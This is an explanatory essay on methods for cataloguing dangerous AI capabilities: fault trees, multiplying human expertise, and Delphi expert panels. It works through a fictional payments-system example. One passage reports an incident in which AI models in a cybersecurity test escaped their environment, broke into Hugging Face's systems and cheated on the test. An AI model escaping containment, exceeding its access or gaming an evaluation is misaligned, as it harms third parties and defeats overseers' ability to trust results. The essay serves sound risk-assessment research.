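This complicates the fifth step of the procedure. An ability that only one company's model provides today may be available to everybody within a year, and a company could then strike it out because attackers already have it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. A safer rule is to strike out only what an actor could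 do without any recent AI model. OpenAI's baseline of the tools available in 2021 has roughly this effect.

### From scenarios to things one can measure

Among the large developers, Meta works backward from outcomes most openly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) compares the companies' cyber thresholds. Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes and threat scenarios, such as an automated attack on a well-defended network or large-scale fraud, while seven other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, define theirs by what a model can do.

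Meta starts with each outcome that meets its four criteria and works back through scenarios to the abilities that would enable them. This is why its framework about catastrophes includes an ability as ordinary-sounding as managing fake accounts automatically. Because Meta requires a scenario it can simulate, its staff can check whether the abilities together are enough to cause the harm.

SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, breaks scenarios down further. It has built nine probability models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its researchers sorted possible attacks by the attacker's resources, the kind of target and the broad method, and then, with four cybersecurity experts, picked nine combinations that they believed carried the most risk. For each one they calculated:

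expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers split an attack's chance of success into stages, using a public classification of attackers' tactics. They included a stage only if failure there would defeat the whole attack, so in a fault tree the stages would sit under an AND gate. They estimated every factor for attackers without AI, matched factors to existing tests of AI hacking ability, and had experts estimate how each factor would change if an AI model could pass harder tests.

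The stages then show where attackers are most likely to fail. SaferAI measures this with the negative logarithm of each stage's chance of success. In an invented example, attackers pass one stage 50 per cent of the time and the next 10 per cent of the time. The negative logarithms are about 0.69 and 2.30, so the second stage accounts for 77 per cent of the difficulty. If AI raises the chance of passing the second stage to 80 per cent, its negative logarithm falls to 0.22, and the first stage then accounts for 76 per cent of the difficulty.

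SaferAI found a shift of this kind in its model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. Without AI, gaining greater permissions on a computer was a tighter bottleneck than moving to other computers, but the best AI of late 2025 reversed that order. Anyone who had ranked the two abilities before AI arrived would have had to rank them again. The models are limited because they assume that defences stay constant as AI improves and that the factors are independent. SaferAI also published them before checking them against real incidents.

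The same reasoning can start from an entry on the list. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) describes smaller abilities that a model must have before it can acquire a more dangerous one. Apollo, which tests models for deception and scheming, calls them "but for" skills because the dangerous action would be impossible without them. It places them on a scale from basic skills to unacceptable risk and wants developers to report each one when they first find it, so that governments get a warning well before a model crosses a red line.

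A fault tree provides a strict check on such claims, because a "but for" ability has to appear in every minimal cut set. In the payments example, staying unnoticed and planning both pass this check for sabotage. Finding flaws fails it because impersonation is an alternative, so an early-warning system that monitored only flaw-finding could miss a model that became dangerous through impersonation. Apollo's scale is therefore most reliable where the people who draw it up have searched thoroughly for alternatives.

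### The car that would not start

People tend not to notice what is missing from a fault tree. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh category called "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

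Other students received a tree with three of the six branches removed, and the instructions told them that the categories shown probably did not cover every possibility. If they had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' failures into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, including those from a repeat of the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

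| Who judged | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students mostly gave the missing share to the branches they could still see. In the first shortened tree, for example, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent. A second study found the same pattern, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought a starting failure was less likely overall. By analogy, a short catalogue could hide parts of the danger and make the whole look smaller.

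Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. On the same shortened tree, the mechanics transferred about 41 per cent of what they should have, and the students 16 per cent. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, but still biased. Expert reviewers of a catalogue will probably notice more gaps than lay readers but still overlook many.

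There are at least three possible reasons for the effect, which Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to separate:

- Availability: people judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and a removed branch no longer prompts them.
- Ambiguity: a cause could fit several categories, so people put it under one that is still visible.
- Credibility: people trust the designer of the tree to have included everything important.

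The researchers varied the credibility of the story that accompanied the tree, and had people produce causes in one task and sort causes into categories in another. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity that a tree's designers could not remove made it worse. Although people had clear expectations about what makes a tree credible, credibility explained none of the effect.

Many lists already carry a warning that they are incomplete. The warning might correct misplaced trust in the list, but a reader who believes it still has to think of the missing entries. Asking reviewers to list causes themselves before they see the draft would probably help more. Ambiguous entries also need attention. In the payments list, "planning over many steps" is so broad that a reviewer could file almost any missing ability under it and conclude that nothing is missing.

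The experiments tested people who judged a finished tree, and people who build one may behave differently. But once builders have drawn two branches, they are in much the same position as the students, looking at a diagram that seems fairly complete.

### Whose catastrophes

Every entry on the payments list comes from a scenario that a member of the group thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the central limitation of current risk analysis, because analysts cannot fully list the possible large-scale harms to which they would assign probabilities. The paper also describes a "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Slovic and colleagues cite an older example, in which the floods that flood-plain managers had recently experienced seemed to limit the size of loss they thought worth worrying about. *Dark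 Speculation* proposes that analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophic scenarios before trying to quantify them.

When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI company frameworks, most received close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores measure written commitments, so a company that looks for new risks without promising to would score poorly. But the companies also tended to start from set categories, such as cyber offence and weapons of mass destruction, and a company that does this will tend to identify only familiar capabilities.

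Backward reasoning also favours scenarios with deliberate attackers, because it is easier to work out what somebody would need to cause an outcome than how it might happen without anybody wanting it. Both branches of the payments tree describe deliberate attacks. A simple remedy is to vary the scenarios along fixed dimensions. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses three for cyber crises: whether anyone intends the outcome, whether access to the capability is concentrated or diffuse, and whether the AI acts by itself or needs human approval. With two options on each, there are eight types of scenario. Nobody intends the outcome in four of them, and the payments group has written nothing for those four.

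A team working backward from a catastrophe might imagine that many banks use AI systems built on the same model to hold suspicious transfers. A false signal reaches all of these systems, and they hold nearly every transfer. The ability behind this failure is handling payments without human approval, which banks would gladly pay for and no saboteur would need.

Some routes to harm are hard to draw as a tree. Koessler and Schuett point out that fault trees reduce causes to events that either happen or don't, arranged in straight chains. A bank run is a loop, since withdrawals frighten other customers into withdrawing, but the payments tree reduces this loop to one entry. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which also starts from the worst outcomes, considers competitive pressure, failures within organisations and interactions among AI systems, and finds that the behaviour of a single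 "rogue AI" cannot represent them all. The preference for attackers thus seems to be a habit of people who use the method, and they can correct it. For some of these causes, though, it is difficult to name a capability to list.

Engineers have missed routes to failure in much simpler systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. If each system had an independent one-in-100 chance of failure, the chance of all five failing together would be one in 10 billion, but a fault tree that produced this figure would have lacked a branch for the fire.

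The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a more favourable case for the backward method. According to CSIS, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 table already included finding software flaws and breaking out of a controlled environment. Few people starting from a catastrophe would have imagined a model breaking into another company to improve its score. But lists made with attackers and takeovers in mind still included the relevant abilities, because different routes to harm often require the same ones.

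### The case for keeping the tree

The best defence of the backward method is that only this kind of reasoning shows why an entry matters. A list compiled another way may well contain abilities that the payments group missed. But to decide whether those abilities belong in the catalogue, somebody has to describe a path from each one to a severe harm, which means drawing a branch of the tree from the other end. Without the path, evaluators cannot tell which actor to imagine, what else that actor would need, or how good a model must be before they should worry.

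The tree also helps when circumstances change. Suppose the fictional country's banks build a fallback that restores payments within a day of any sabotage. The group can see that the sabotage branch no longer leads to a week-long failure, so it should reconsider the four entries under that branch but not the two under the bank run. With only the list, it would have to argue about all six again.

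## Working forward from human expertise

The payments group's tree contains only abilities that lie on a route somebody imagined. The forward method instead starts with abilities that people already have and works forward to the harm each could do in an AI system. It uses the question behind Karnofsky's list: what risks might follow if an AI model had the cognitive abilities of some type of human expert, and people could copy it, run it at scale and give it to many users?

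This question is easier to answer than most about future AI because people already know what an expert such as a securities trader can do, how long the training takes and what the work costs. The analyst only has to imagine a larger supply of that expertise. Much of the harm that experts could do never happens, because experts are scarce and very few of them want to do it. Karnofsky makes this argument about chemical and biological weapons, where only a small percentage of people have the expertise and hardly any of those would misuse it. An equally expert AI adviser would help anyone who had access to it and could get past its safeguards.

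### The procedure and its multipliers

A group can turn the question into a routine:

1. Choose an inventory of human abilities.
2. Take one entry and suppose that an AI system does it as well as a good professional.
3. Apply four multipliers: the number of copies, speed, price and availability to novices.
4. Write down any severe harm that becomes possible, and how.
5. Go on to the next entry, keeping a note of those that produced nothing.

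Some invented figures illustrate the effect of the multipliers. A skilled impersonator phones 30 bank employees a day and fools one in 300, or one every ten days. At a wage of $200 a day, each success costs $2,000, so only valuable targets are worth the trouble. A thousand AI copies making 90 calls a day each would fool 300 people a day at the same success rate. If each success cost $2, almost any target would be worth calling.

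The result is too high because banks would adapt, as Karnofsky expected them to do with fraud. It is more useful to estimate the harm that could occur before anybody reacted, so speed matters more than it first appears.

Copies can also matter when the work is lawful. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the top AI research teams had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each. A model that could do their work might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more, which might dramatically accelerate AI progress. No individual researcher could have that effect, so a group that considered the profession without the multipliers would find no hazard to list.

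Researchers can estimate how much an AI adviser would help novices before that AI exists. Karnofsky suggests giving people harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and letting some of them consult a human expert who stands in for the future AI, perhaps by instant message. If the advised group did no better than the others, an AI as skilled as the expert would probably add little, although it might still help more than the expert did because it would be available for longer.

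### Four inventories

The group's choice of inventory determines what it will examine. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's public database of occupations, describes work. Psychologists have taxonomies of the mental abilities behind that work, the best known being the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes the OECD's scales for comparing AI with people. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents an "aspect-oriented" taxonomy designed for finding hazards.

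| Inventory | What an entry describes | Size and structure |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET | A task within an occupation | 923 occupations with data; more than 19,000 tasks, under more than 2,000 detailed, 325 intermediate and 41 general activities |
| Cattell–Horn–Carroll model | A mental ability in which people differ | One general ability, between 10 and 20 broad ones and more than 70 narrow ones |
| OECD indicators | A domain of human ability | Nine scales with five levels each |
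| Wisakanto and colleagues | An "aspect" of an AI system or of the world it affects | Four categories, ten groups and about 60 aspects, with specific hazards beneath them |

An occupational database is the most concrete of the four. A group member who reads a task can picture someone doing it, and then a thousand copies doing it. The OECD rejected tasks as a basis for its own scales, partly because nobody can grasp thousands of them at once. It also objected that one task usually draws on several abilities, which an advance in AI may affect differently. That is a serious drawback when explaining AI progress to the public, but it matters less when looking for harms, because harm also comes from several abilities at once.

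By contrast, psychological taxonomies such as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model include broad abilities like fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory and processing speed. Psychologists arrived at such lists by giving many people many tests and seeing which scores rose and fell together. This technique can reveal an ability only if people differ in it, so it misses abilities that everyone has to the same degree and abilities that nobody has. The listed abilities are also only indirectly linked to harm, since an ability like short-term memory can't cause a catastrophe on its own.

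The OECD worked with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. Its nine scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. "Manipulation" on the OECD's scale means handling objects, but in most catalogues of hazards it means influencing people, so merging the lists by heading would conflate the two. *Overview of current AI capabilities* placed AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Those ratings date from November 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest, but the scales remain usable.

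The OECD's nine indicators are quick to go through, but they are too broad to put straight into a catalogue, because one of them, language, contributes to almost any harm an AI system could do. They are better used to check an occupational list for abilities it neglects. The OECD has since made this easier by mapping the indicators to occupations, as Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports.

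Wisakanto and colleagues' taxonomy is broader. It covers a system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (what its surroundings let it do, for example through tools, money and access) and the impact domains where harm occurs. Assessors imagine one aspect at a time at the highest level plausible for the system and hold the others constant. If a new harm becomes possible, that level is worth watching. Assessors also look for harm from incompetence, which Karnofsky's question leaves out because it concerns an AI that does the expert's job well.

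The taxonomy's weak point is its vocabulary. Few people could recognise "integrative cognitive orchestration" or "meta-agency" in a colleague, and two assessors could easily understand the terms differently. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately chose breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They released the taxonomy with a spreadsheet tool that was in its first user tests, and offered no comparison showing that assessors found more hazards with it than without it.

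An occupational database is probably the best choice for a first pass because an ordinary working group can use it without training. The aspect-oriented taxonomy is more useful afterwards, for finding what the group overlooked by working from a list of jobs.

### One row worked through

Penetration testers attack a client's computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. O*NET's *Penetration Testers* lists 22 tasks, five of which concern planning or carrying out attacks. Most of the others are ordinary office work, such as writing audit reports, giving presentations and updating company policies. A group looking for hazards can pass over these quickly and concentrate on tasks like identifying weaknesses in a security system.

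| Multiplier | What changes in the payments example |
|---|---|
| Number of copies | An attacker can examine every bank in the country in the same week |
| Speed | Flaws may come to light faster than software makers can repair them |
| Price | Small banks and obscure suppliers become worth examining |
| Availability to novices | People who could never have found a flaw can now obtain one |

The group lists "finding software flaws" as an entry and records the possible harm as an attacker getting into several payment systems before anyone repairs them.

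The task list has no entry for staying unnoticed inside a network, though every sabotage route identified by the backward method required it. Simulating an attacker's techniques may involve some concealment, but a tester with the client's permission has much less to hide. The lawful version of a trade can therefore lack the ability a criminal most needs.

The list is also old. According to My Next Move's *Data sources for Penetration Testers*, analysts wrote the task statements in 2020. Computer security has changed a good deal since then. The database's maintainers update it every quarter, but they cannot revise every occupation each time.

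### The payments example by profession

The group now goes through the professions that a payment system depends on, along with a few that could disturb it from outside. Seven of them produce an entry. Several others, such as branch manager, produce none, because payments would continue even with a thousand copies of a branch manager at work.

| Profession | Ability | What the multipliers add |
|---|---|---|
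| Penetration tester | Finding software flaws | A search of every bank and supplier at once |
| Help-desk worker | Impersonating staff | Convincing calls to thousands of employees for little money |
| Publicist | Spreading rumours | A different version of the rumour for each customer |
| Payments operations manager | Knowing settlement systems | Years of specialist knowledge in the hands of a novice |
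| Securities trader | Trading at scale | Sales quick and large enough to make customers doubt a bank |
| Document examiner | Forging documents | Consistent false paperwork in any quantity |
| Software developer | Slipping faults into code | More altered code than reviewers can check |

Three of the abilities also appeared in the tree, but knowledge of settlement systems did not. Settlement is the stage at which banks pay each other what they owe from their customers' payments. The people who drew the tree concentrated on getting into a system and staying there, and assumed the attacker would know what to damage. An intruder without that knowledge might cause an hour of trouble instead of a week. The group found the entry because it came across someone whose whole job is to know how these systems work.

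Wisakanto and colleagues helpfully treat knowledge as a separate category. Their nine-level scale for knowledge of public security and critical systems runs from no understanding to more than humanity collectively knows. At level 4, a system can apply standard procedures to managing infrastructure but struggles with complex situations. At level 5, it has an advanced understanding of where infrastructure is vulnerable. The payments group would begin to worry somewhere between those two levels, and an evaluator could write test questions to find out whether a model had passed that point.

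Trading is the weakest entry. A falling share price doesn't stop anyone from buying groceries with a card, so the harm still depends on frightened customers moving their money. But trading could cause trouble without an attacker. If many firms used copies of the same model, the copies might all decide to sell at once. Wisakanto and colleagues call this "correlation", a harm that emerges from many similar decisions and that a test of one copy would not reveal. The payments tree contained only deliberate attacks, so the forward method has added a new kind of hazard, even from a doubtful entry.

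The entries for forging documents and hiding faults in code came from reversing lawful skills. A document examiner knows what makes a forgery fail, and so what a good one needs. A developer who can find a subtle fault can usually write one. The inventories don't include this step, so a group that read the task lists literally would miss both entries. The ability to hide faults in code would be dangerous in a misaligned coding system as well as in a criminal's hands, and the 2023 table by Shevlane and colleagues included it under cyber-offence.

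### Abilities that no human has

A method that multiplies human abilities can't identify abilities that humans don't have. The OECD distinguishes two ways in which AI can surpass people. A quantitatively superhuman system does what people do, but faster, more accurately or with more data, while a qualitatively superhuman system does things beyond the scope of human ability. The multipliers handle quantitative gains fairly well but don't cover qualitative ones. The OECD's scales don't cover them either, because level 5 equals full human ability, though the organisation has said that future versions may go further.

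Software security is a documented case of AI results overtaking those of human experts. Bengio and colleagues reported a steep rise in discovered vulnerabilities. This was a quantitative gain, and someone working from the penetration tester's row would have predicted it.

The pace of human researchers working alone is therefore no longer a sound basis for judging how many flaws in that software an attacker is likely to have, and repairs have to speed up. Damage may not rise as steeply, because defenders may find the flaws first, many flaws may be of little use to an attacker, and an attacker needs much more than a flaw. Karnofsky mentions NotPetya, a cyberattack in 2017 that did an estimated $10 billion of damage and relied largely on two exploits, the tools that put a flaw to use. A simple count of flaws is therefore a poor guide to damage, and Karnofsky's own entry on the subject specifies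 that the flaws must be new and of high value.

A hypothetical case from cryptography is harder for the method. A cipher protects payments only while nobody can solve the mathematical problem behind it in a reasonable time. The payments group might look up mathematicians in its inventory, find research and teaching among their tasks, and move on. The inventory would not list breaking the cipher, because mathematicians cannot do it. If an AI system then discovered a fast solution, the group's catalogue would have no entry for that capability.

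Even then, the discovery would endanger payments only if the solution applied to the exact problem that the banks' cipher uses, worked at the key size they have chosen, and ran on computers that an attacker could afford. A proof that a fast method exists may meet none of these conditions. If a method met them all, the banks would have to replace the cipher, and the danger would last until they had done so.

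Karnofsky's remedy is to define each superhuman entry by a measurable quantity. He uses the rate at which people using AI discover valuable software flaws, the number of people persuaded per dollar, and the pace of AI progress compared with 2022 to 2024. To test the first, evaluators could give vulnerability researchers early access to a model and see how much faster they found such flaws.

A measure of this kind captures the result however the AI achieves it. Karnofsky argues that in AI research, models might develop different skills from human researchers and still accelerate progress just as much. A measure of overall progress would detect this acceleration even if a test modelled on a researcher's daily tasks missed it.

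The remedy is partial because somebody must first decide what to measure, and all three of Karnofsky's quantities concern things people already do. It also works best when a quantity rises gradually. The number of flaws found per month can give years of warning, but the number of ciphers broken may stay at zero until the capability is already dangerous.

Wisakanto and colleagues try to allow for the unknown by continuing their scales past human ability. On their scale for how well a system models the world, level 8 extends to "transcendent or alternate planes of existence", and level 9 is a complete model of the system's own that humans cannot access. These descriptions will at least remind an assessor that the scale extends past human ability, but it is difficult to see what test an evaluator could build from them.

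### Trades and skills missing from the inventories

A job database is a poor place to look for criminals' professional skills. O*NET has no profile for forgers, money launderers or confidence tricksters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *SOC User Guide* explains that the 2000 version of the US occupational classification was meant to cover all work for pay or profit, which would seem to include professional forgery. But the government designed the classification solely for statistics, as the Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* emphasises, and had no reason to list every human skill. Most of O*NET's detailed information also comes from job holders and occupational experts, according to its *What's New?* page, and forgers rarely take part in government surveys.

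For computer crime, the gap is easy to fill. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend borrowing from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. An assessor would find phishing listed under initial access, for example, and could add an AI system that writes a convincing message for each victim. The payments group would also find concealment there. Other illicit trades have no catalogue as convenient, so the group would do better to talk to the investigators who pursue them.

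Karnofsky leaves out physical skill for a different reason. He assumes that AI works remotely, so his cyber entries cover software flaws but not spies who enter a building. By contrast, two of the OECD's nine scales concern robots, and Wisakanto and colleagues include physical action among their capabilities. Karnofsky's assumption keeps the exercise manageable, but a remote worker can also hire people or persuade them to do things. In the payments example, an AI system that couldn't enter a data centre might still persuade a technician to do so.

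Tacit skill, which people have but cannot fully put into words, is harder to list. An experienced payments manager may sense that a system is about to fail without being able to explain how. The analysts who write task statements can record only what someone can describe. A group may therefore overlook an ability that an AI system has picked up from examples, or assume that a system can do a job because it knows the written procedure. In the laboratory studies in the CSIS guide, AI improved written protocols but had no significant effect on completing practical work, which is a reason to be wary of the second mistake.

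Going through an inventory one entry at a time also misses combinations. The seven payments entries form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. Knowing settlement systems and slipping faults into code are each worrying, but someone who could do both would know exactly where a fault would do damage. Wisakanto and colleagues provide a matrix for examining pairs of aspects. With 60 aspects, there are 1,770 pairs and more than 34,000 groups of three, so for larger combinations they advise assessors to start from known or imagined threats instead of trying every one. The group is then writing scenarios again, as it did for the tree.

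Some combinations pair a strength with a weakness. A human expert who plans brilliantly usually also notices when a plan is about to hurt someone. An AI system may plan just as well but fail to notice the harm, and no profession in the database has that profile. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system that manages a financial market with a flawed understanding of cause and effect, and makes disastrous decisions. A group that assumes the AI is as good as a human trader will not think of this, because a trader with that flaw would probably have lost the job.

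The method's remaining difficulty is the length of the list. At two minutes per task, one person would need about 16 working weeks to review all 19,000 tasks in the occupational database, and would spend most of that time on harmless ones. Reviewing the 2,000 or so detailed activities first would take less than two weeks, and the group could then examine only the tasks under activities that looked dangerous. The 41 general activities would take an hour and a half, but they are so broad that nearly all of them could contribute to some harm.

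Karnofsky shortened his own list by letting one entry stand for several. He used AI research as an early sign of automated research in other fields, such as robotics and surveillance, because developers are especially likely to train their models for it and because its experiments give quick results. This shortcut is reasonable if models do learn to automate AI research first. But a reader of the finished list would find no entry for surveillance research and could easily conclude that nobody had considered it dangerous. The group can prevent that by listing the abilities each such entry represents.

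## Asking expert panels

So far the payments group has relied on what its own members know or can look up. It could also ask outside experts to list and sort threats, as Karnofsky proposed, but those are two separate tasks. A panel that lists threats answers an open question, such as which AI abilities could help cause a week without electronic payments. Sorting threats means rating the entries on a list that somebody else supplies.

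Experts can be asked to suggest risks that are missing from a list or to rate the ones already on it. These tasks are easy to confuse because both can produce a ranked list backed by many experts, but rating can improve the order of a list without making it more complete. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate listed risks, and a reader who sees that number could easily assume that they had also searched for gaps.

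### The Delphi procedure

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, which is a survey in several rounds. It usually goes like this:

1. The organisers send every expert the same questions.
2. The experts answer separately and anonymously, often with reasons.
3. The organisers summarise the answers and send the summary to everyone.
4. The experts answer again, and may keep or change what they said.
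5. After the last round, the organisers combine the answers into a group result, such as the median.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced the repeated rounds in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the aim as getting the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. The name Delphi refers to the Greek oracle. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) thought the name somewhat misleading because little about the procedure is oracular.

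Dalkey wanted to avoid the faults of committees. The person who talks most has a lot of influence, although talking has little to do with knowledge. Much of the conversation serves individual or group interests without helping to solve the problem, and members feel pressure to conform. In 1968, RAND compared discussion with anonymous feedback in ten experiments with groups of 11 to 30 university students, who gave about 13,000 answers to the kind of factual questions you could look up in an almanac. More often than not, discussion made a group's estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate.

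Taking the median helps too, because it is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, and usually closer than most of them. Suppose five people estimate the number of bank branches in a city as 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90. The median, 40, is closer to the true number than 20 and 30 are if the true number is higher than 40, and closer than 60 and 90 are if it is lower.

When a panel's ratings are combined into a median, one expert's overestimate can offset another's underestimate, but no calculation can add a hazard that nobody thought of. The most valuable answer on a listing panel may come from one person, whose view would barely affect the median on a rating panel. The RAND experiments are therefore decent evidence for using Delphi to rate entries, but they don't show how well it finds them.

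Even for ratings, the evidence on expert panels comes from questions with known answers. Dalkey distinguished knowledge from opinion, which has some evidence behind it, and from speculation, which has little or none. Judgements about future AI harms fall between opinion and speculation.

Researchers also dispute what agreement in a Delphi study means. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that answers usually converge strongly over successive rounds. The experts may be learning from each other's reasons, or they may just be moving their answers towards the middle. *Delphi Critique* attributes the agreement to "manipulated group suggestion" and argues that expert and lay opinions are indistinguishable in most cases.

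*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes an early version of the procedure, in which the organisers invite experts whose answers fall outside the middle half of responses to defend or reconsider them. Changing an answer takes less effort than defending it, so some experts will probably drift towards the middle without being persuaded. In the RAND results, accuracy improved along with agreement, which counts against the strongest form of the criticism, but nobody can check accuracy in this way for a catastrophe that has not happened.

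### The 2026 study of 24 risks

The study by Saeri and colleagues came from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The experts answered the rounds in September, October and November 2025.

Each expert picked the risks they knew about from a list of 24 and, except in one question about their top concerns, rated only those. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable but less tangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

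The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. In later rounds, the experts could see how others had answered and read their comments, along with summaries, before deciding whether to change their own ratings.

| Risk | Experts who chose it | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
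|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Of the 24 risks, "dangerous capabilities" had the highest mean probability of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, at 21.5 per cent. Its lead over weapons and cyberattacks was half a percentage point, which is too small to be meaningful given the width of the intervals. Under business as usual, 18 of the risks had a probability of at least 10 per cent. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent.

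These averages also hide a lot of disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks without historical precedents, including dangerous capabilities. A mean of 21.5 per cent could come from a panel in which everyone says roughly that, or from one in which a quarter of the members say 71 per cent and the rest say 5. Peter Slattery, a member of the research team, told MIT Sloan's magazine that the team was identifying things that experts think deserve attention now, without claiming that they would definitely happen (Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*).

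### A whole catalogue in one row

The research team, not the experts, chose the 24 risks. It took them from an existing taxonomy and gave the panel a standard definition of each. Saeri and colleagues do not report asking anyone to name missing risks, either in the paper or in its supplementary files.

The definition of "dangerous capabilities" names eight of the nine entries in the 2023 table by Shevlane and colleagues, so the panel rated almost the whole catalogue as a single item. Its 21.5 per cent is a reason to take such catalogues seriously, but it can't be used to decide whether persuasion is more dangerous than self-proliferation, or whether the payments group should add knowledge of settlement systems.

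The rows also differ in kind. Slattery described competitive dynamics to Burnham as a risk that creates other risks, whereas false information is closer to a harm. Some rows overlap. If a terrorist used AI to help make a biological weapon, the case would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues accept this, and explain that finer categories would have overburdened experts whose questionnaire was already very long.

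The fixed categories made it hard for some experts to say what they meant. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the scale had no place for harm to an AI system. The researchers left those ratings out of the main figures and warned against reading the low scores as a judgement that the subject is unimportant. One expert asked for an extra category of affected people, to cover those who are refused a bank loan because of a biased system. Experts evidently point out gaps without being asked, and a direct question would probably have produced more suggestions.

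The severity scale also had a gap between "severe" financial loss, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" loss, which began at $100 billion, because the researchers had raised the upper threshold after a pilot test. The week-long payments failure, which would cost the fictional country about $12.5 billion, falls in this gap. One panellist might choose "severe", since the scale lists a nationwide internet blackout as an example of severe infrastructure damage, but another could reasonably choose differently.

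The experts' comments suggest they were not all measuring the same thing. Some compared yearly losses from fraud or cyberattacks with a threshold of $20 billion a year, presumably the $100 billion spread over five years, and concluded that the world had already passed it. One wondered whether to count all harm involving AI or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society overall was thriving.

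The five boxes may also have pushed the probabilities up. An expert who had no idea what to expect and divided the points evenly would put 20 per cent on catastrophe. The panel clearly didn't do that for every risk, but experts may feel some pull to put something in each box, just as the students with the car that wouldn't start spread their estimates over whichever branches they could see.

### Who answered, and about what

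The researchers could track responses to 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those people (20 per cent) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be more concerned than experts in general.

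Of the 211 panellists who gave a region, 79 per cent were in Europe or North America. Two were in Africa and three in Latin America and the Caribbean. Such a panel could easily miss harms that depend on local conditions. In the payments example, a failure would unfold differently in a country where most people pay by mobile phone and few have a bank card.

Nearly half of the panelists who named an employer worked at universities, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. By contrast, most of the 2023 table's authors worked at such companies. A panel like this is less likely to share the companies' point of view, but it knows less about their unreleased models.

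Letting panellists choose their own fields creates further problems. They claimed expertise in more than eight risks each on average, or 2,296 claims in total, which suggests a fairly generous idea of expertise. Dalkey found that people's combined ratings of their own competence gave a meaningful estimate of a group's accuracy, which is some support for relying on such claims. But somebody who has spent years on a risk may have chosen it because it seemed alarming. And because a different group rated each risk, differences between the ratings may partly reflect differences between the groups.

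When all the experts could choose up to three top concerns from the full list, the order changed:

- weapons and cyberattacks: 26.8 per cent of experts
- power centralisation: 23.5 per cent
- disinformation and influence: 22.1 per cent
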